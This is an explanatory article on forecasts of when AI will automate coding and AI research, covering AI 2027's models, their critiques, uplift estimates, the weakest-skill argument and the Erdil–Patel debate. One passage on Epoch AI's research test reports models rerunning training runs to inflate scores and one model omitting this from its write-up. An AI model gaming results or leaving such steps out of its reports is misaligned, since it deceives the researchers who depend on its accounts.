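Their first model extends METR's time horizon, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. This was 15 minutes in early 2025, and their central estimate of its doubling time was 4.5 months. The difficult step is choosing the time horizon that corresponds to a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose 10 working years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, and Nikola Jurkovic chose six working weeks. At a constant doubling time starting from early 2025, AI would reach Lifland's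 threshold after 16 doublings, or six years, and Jurkovic's after 10 doublings, or a little under four years.

Lifland and Jurkovic also estimated a 40 to 45% probability that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. That would shorten the wait to about three years for Lifland's threshold and two and a half years for Jurkovic's. Both forecasters had a median of 2027 in simulations that also allowed for cost, unreleased models and AI's help with research.

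The second model, "benchmarks and gaps", is closer to a bottom-up forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to the best scores on five of the seven RE-Bench tasks and predicted that models would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, during 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was still 1.13. They then listed what a system that had mastered RE-Bench would still lack, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the medians.

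| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Greater speed and lower cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
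| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation shortens these totals because AI gradually speeds up the research. The resulting medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After considering factors outside the models, the forecasters moved them to 2030, 2028 and 2033. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch explains that governments might intervene, and that leading companies might stumble or not give the goal full priority.

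Even the people behind the forecast mostly expected superhuman coders later than the scenario did. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had tried to describe the most likely timeline, though whether that meant the median or the mode (the most probable single year) was debatable. A long tail of late dates pushed the median later than the mode. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland's mode was 2027 and his median was December 2028.

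### Criticism and replies

The accelerating curve was a weak point of the time-horizon model. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2028. The forecast therefore depends little on the starting point. If AI had started at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, it would have reached Lifland's threshold only about four months later.

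Lifland replied in May 2025 that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lower the chance of acceleration. He replaced the fixed chance with one that starts lower and rises as time horizons lengthen. He also allowed for diminishing returns to research effort, which had a bigger effect. These and some smaller changes moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030.

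The code also contained an error. In a typical case, at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, it multiplied the pace of research by 3.06 to account for AI's help, instead of the 1.87 the forecasters intended. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this made the median forecast about nine months earlier.

*Comments on AI 2027* raises the more basic objection that people are bad at guessing which skills a task requires, so they discover new gaps each time AI closes the known ones. A respondent there replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real coding, but conceded that people had once thought solving chess would require general intelligence. The row for overlooked gaps is meant to allow for this, but nobody can estimate its value from data.

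### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group replaced both models with the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The group still extrapolates METR's time horizon, but as a function of effective compute instead of calendar time. The projected time horizon therefore grows more slowly if growth in compute or staff slows, and faster as AI takes over more of the research.

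The new model moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from 2027–2028 to 2032. The group attributes most of that shift to one revised assumption, that AI will speed up research less than before in the period before it can fully automate coding. The group says such modelling changes altered its views more than any new evidence about AI did. The dates are therefore sensitive to assumptions that no benchmark can test.

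*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two more ways to set the threshold, because it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and because people strongly disagree about how much the growth of time horizons will accelerate. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An engineer who works twice as fast with AI has an uplift of 2. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate.

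Daniel Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in summer 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The doubling applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028. The starting value is very uncertain. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's own staff reported an average of 4, which may be too high. With Kokotajlo's other two estimates, starting at 1.04 gives spring 2030 and starting at 4 gives autumn 2027.

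Kokotajlo found it striking that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. But the three estimates share the same projections of compute and staff, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. The estimates also assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible, with no government or voluntary slowdown.

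### The weakest skill

All these forecasts depend on how skills combine into a job. If a job needs every skill and nobody can step in where AI fails, AI's weakest skill determines when it can do the job. If people or other software can fill the gaps, AI's average skill is a better guide to how useful it will be.

Suppose a job needs ten skills. AI now scores 80% on nine of them and 10% on the tenth, which is perhaps the ability to notice when instructions make no sense. The job counts as automated when AI scores at least 90% on every skill. The table compares that date with the date when the average score reaches 90%, for several rates of progress in logits per year.

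| Progress on the nine strong skills | Progress on the weak skill | Years until every skill reaches 90% | Years until the average reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

Changing the rate of progress on the weak skill moves the wait for full automation between 2.2 and 8.8 years, but barely affects the average. Halving the rate for the other nine does not delay full automation. A forecaster who tracks a general index would predict the average fairly well but could miss the date of full automation by years. The shared factor still matters to the extent that the weak skill responds to it. If general progress lifts all ten skills at the same rate, doubling that rate halves the wait.

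Suppose a person takes over the weak skill. If each skill takes a tenth of the working time and AI does the other nine almost instantly, that person can do the work of ten people. Uplift measures this multiple, so an uplift of 20 means that people still do about 5% of the original work. Employers could see large effects long before AI could do the whole job alone.

The argument favours bottom-up forecasts for full automation, provided that forecasters know which skills it requires. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the US government's database of occupations, tries to list them for AI research. It divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Epoch AI calls it a first attempt and suggests extrapolating the share of automated tasks over time. An average of the ratings would hide the least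 automated tasks, which are the ones the argument is about.

### Can AI invent a training method?

Evidence from 2026 shows large differences between skills. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a time horizon of months at 50% reliability, but more like hours or days at 90%, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Progress on other software tasks has been much slower. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise finds, from two case studies, that success on easily checked tasks has not carried over to open-ended research.

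*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a complete research project. Each was asked to find a new way to improve a model after pretraining, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published that method too recently for either model to have seen it.

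GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for its much slower training. Its method also seems to be copied from older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. The two models had almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index would not have predicted this difference. However, one attempt each is too few to establish that the difference is real.

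Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Claude Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. Researchers would have to check everything such a model reported, which would remove much of the benefit of delegating the work.

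Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were trained on more recent data and had apparently memorised details of the human method, yet neither fully matched it. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, but add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models would have scored far worse a year earlier. The test covers one method in one area, so it is evidence that models lacked some necessary skill in October, but it gives little idea of how long they will lack it.

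### Erdil's long timelines and Patel's short ones

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long expected slower automation than most people in the field. In *AI Timelines*, an early discussion, Erdil's median for automating 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years for all remote work and set out the reasons:

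- No benchmark measures the ability to do remote work, so Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue. He put the world's wages for remote work at about $20 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue would reach that in seven to eight years at a constant growth rate, but he expected growth to slow, as internet companies' revenue growth did after 2000.
- Better AI researchers would not help much without more compute for experiments and more data from the real world.
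- AI has its greatest advantage on tasks that human brains did not evolve to do, such as arithmetic. Its lead in speed and cost shrinks on practical work with many steps.
- AI may initially need as much compute as the brains it replaces. Erdil estimated that the world's data centres could exceed the combined computing power of all human brains in about 20 years, if spending on them reached $10 trillion a year.

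The last of these is also a biological anchor, applied to running AI instead of training it. The choice of anchor matters a lot, since the same kind of reasoning gives 2030 in the updated version of Davidson's calculation. Erdil's revenue argument has weakened because AI companies' revenue has since grown much faster than forecasters expected.

By contrast, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, shortened his forecast in autumn 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

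The main reason is mathematics, where models went from failing school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Patel argues that AI research suits models even better, because mathematicians want understanding while AI companies mostly want whatever improves training, which persistent trial and error can find. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and judged that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

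Patel accepts much of the weakest-skill argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current models cannot simply take over office jobs, because they lack basic abilities to learn. But he claims that AI research doesn't require the missing skills, and that automated researchers will then find ways to give models those skills. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) answers Erdil's point about data similarly. It argues that today's methods would need a huge amount of data on every job, but that automated researchers could first invent methods that need less.

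Epoch AI's test counts against the comparison with mathematics. A program can check a proof conclusively, but training results vary by chance, and the models used that variation to make useless methods look good. METR's finding at Anthropic fits both views, since people there still do the work that AI leaves undone.

Erdil and Kokotajlo debated each other in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). By then, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. He gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself within three years without extra compute, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated that year.
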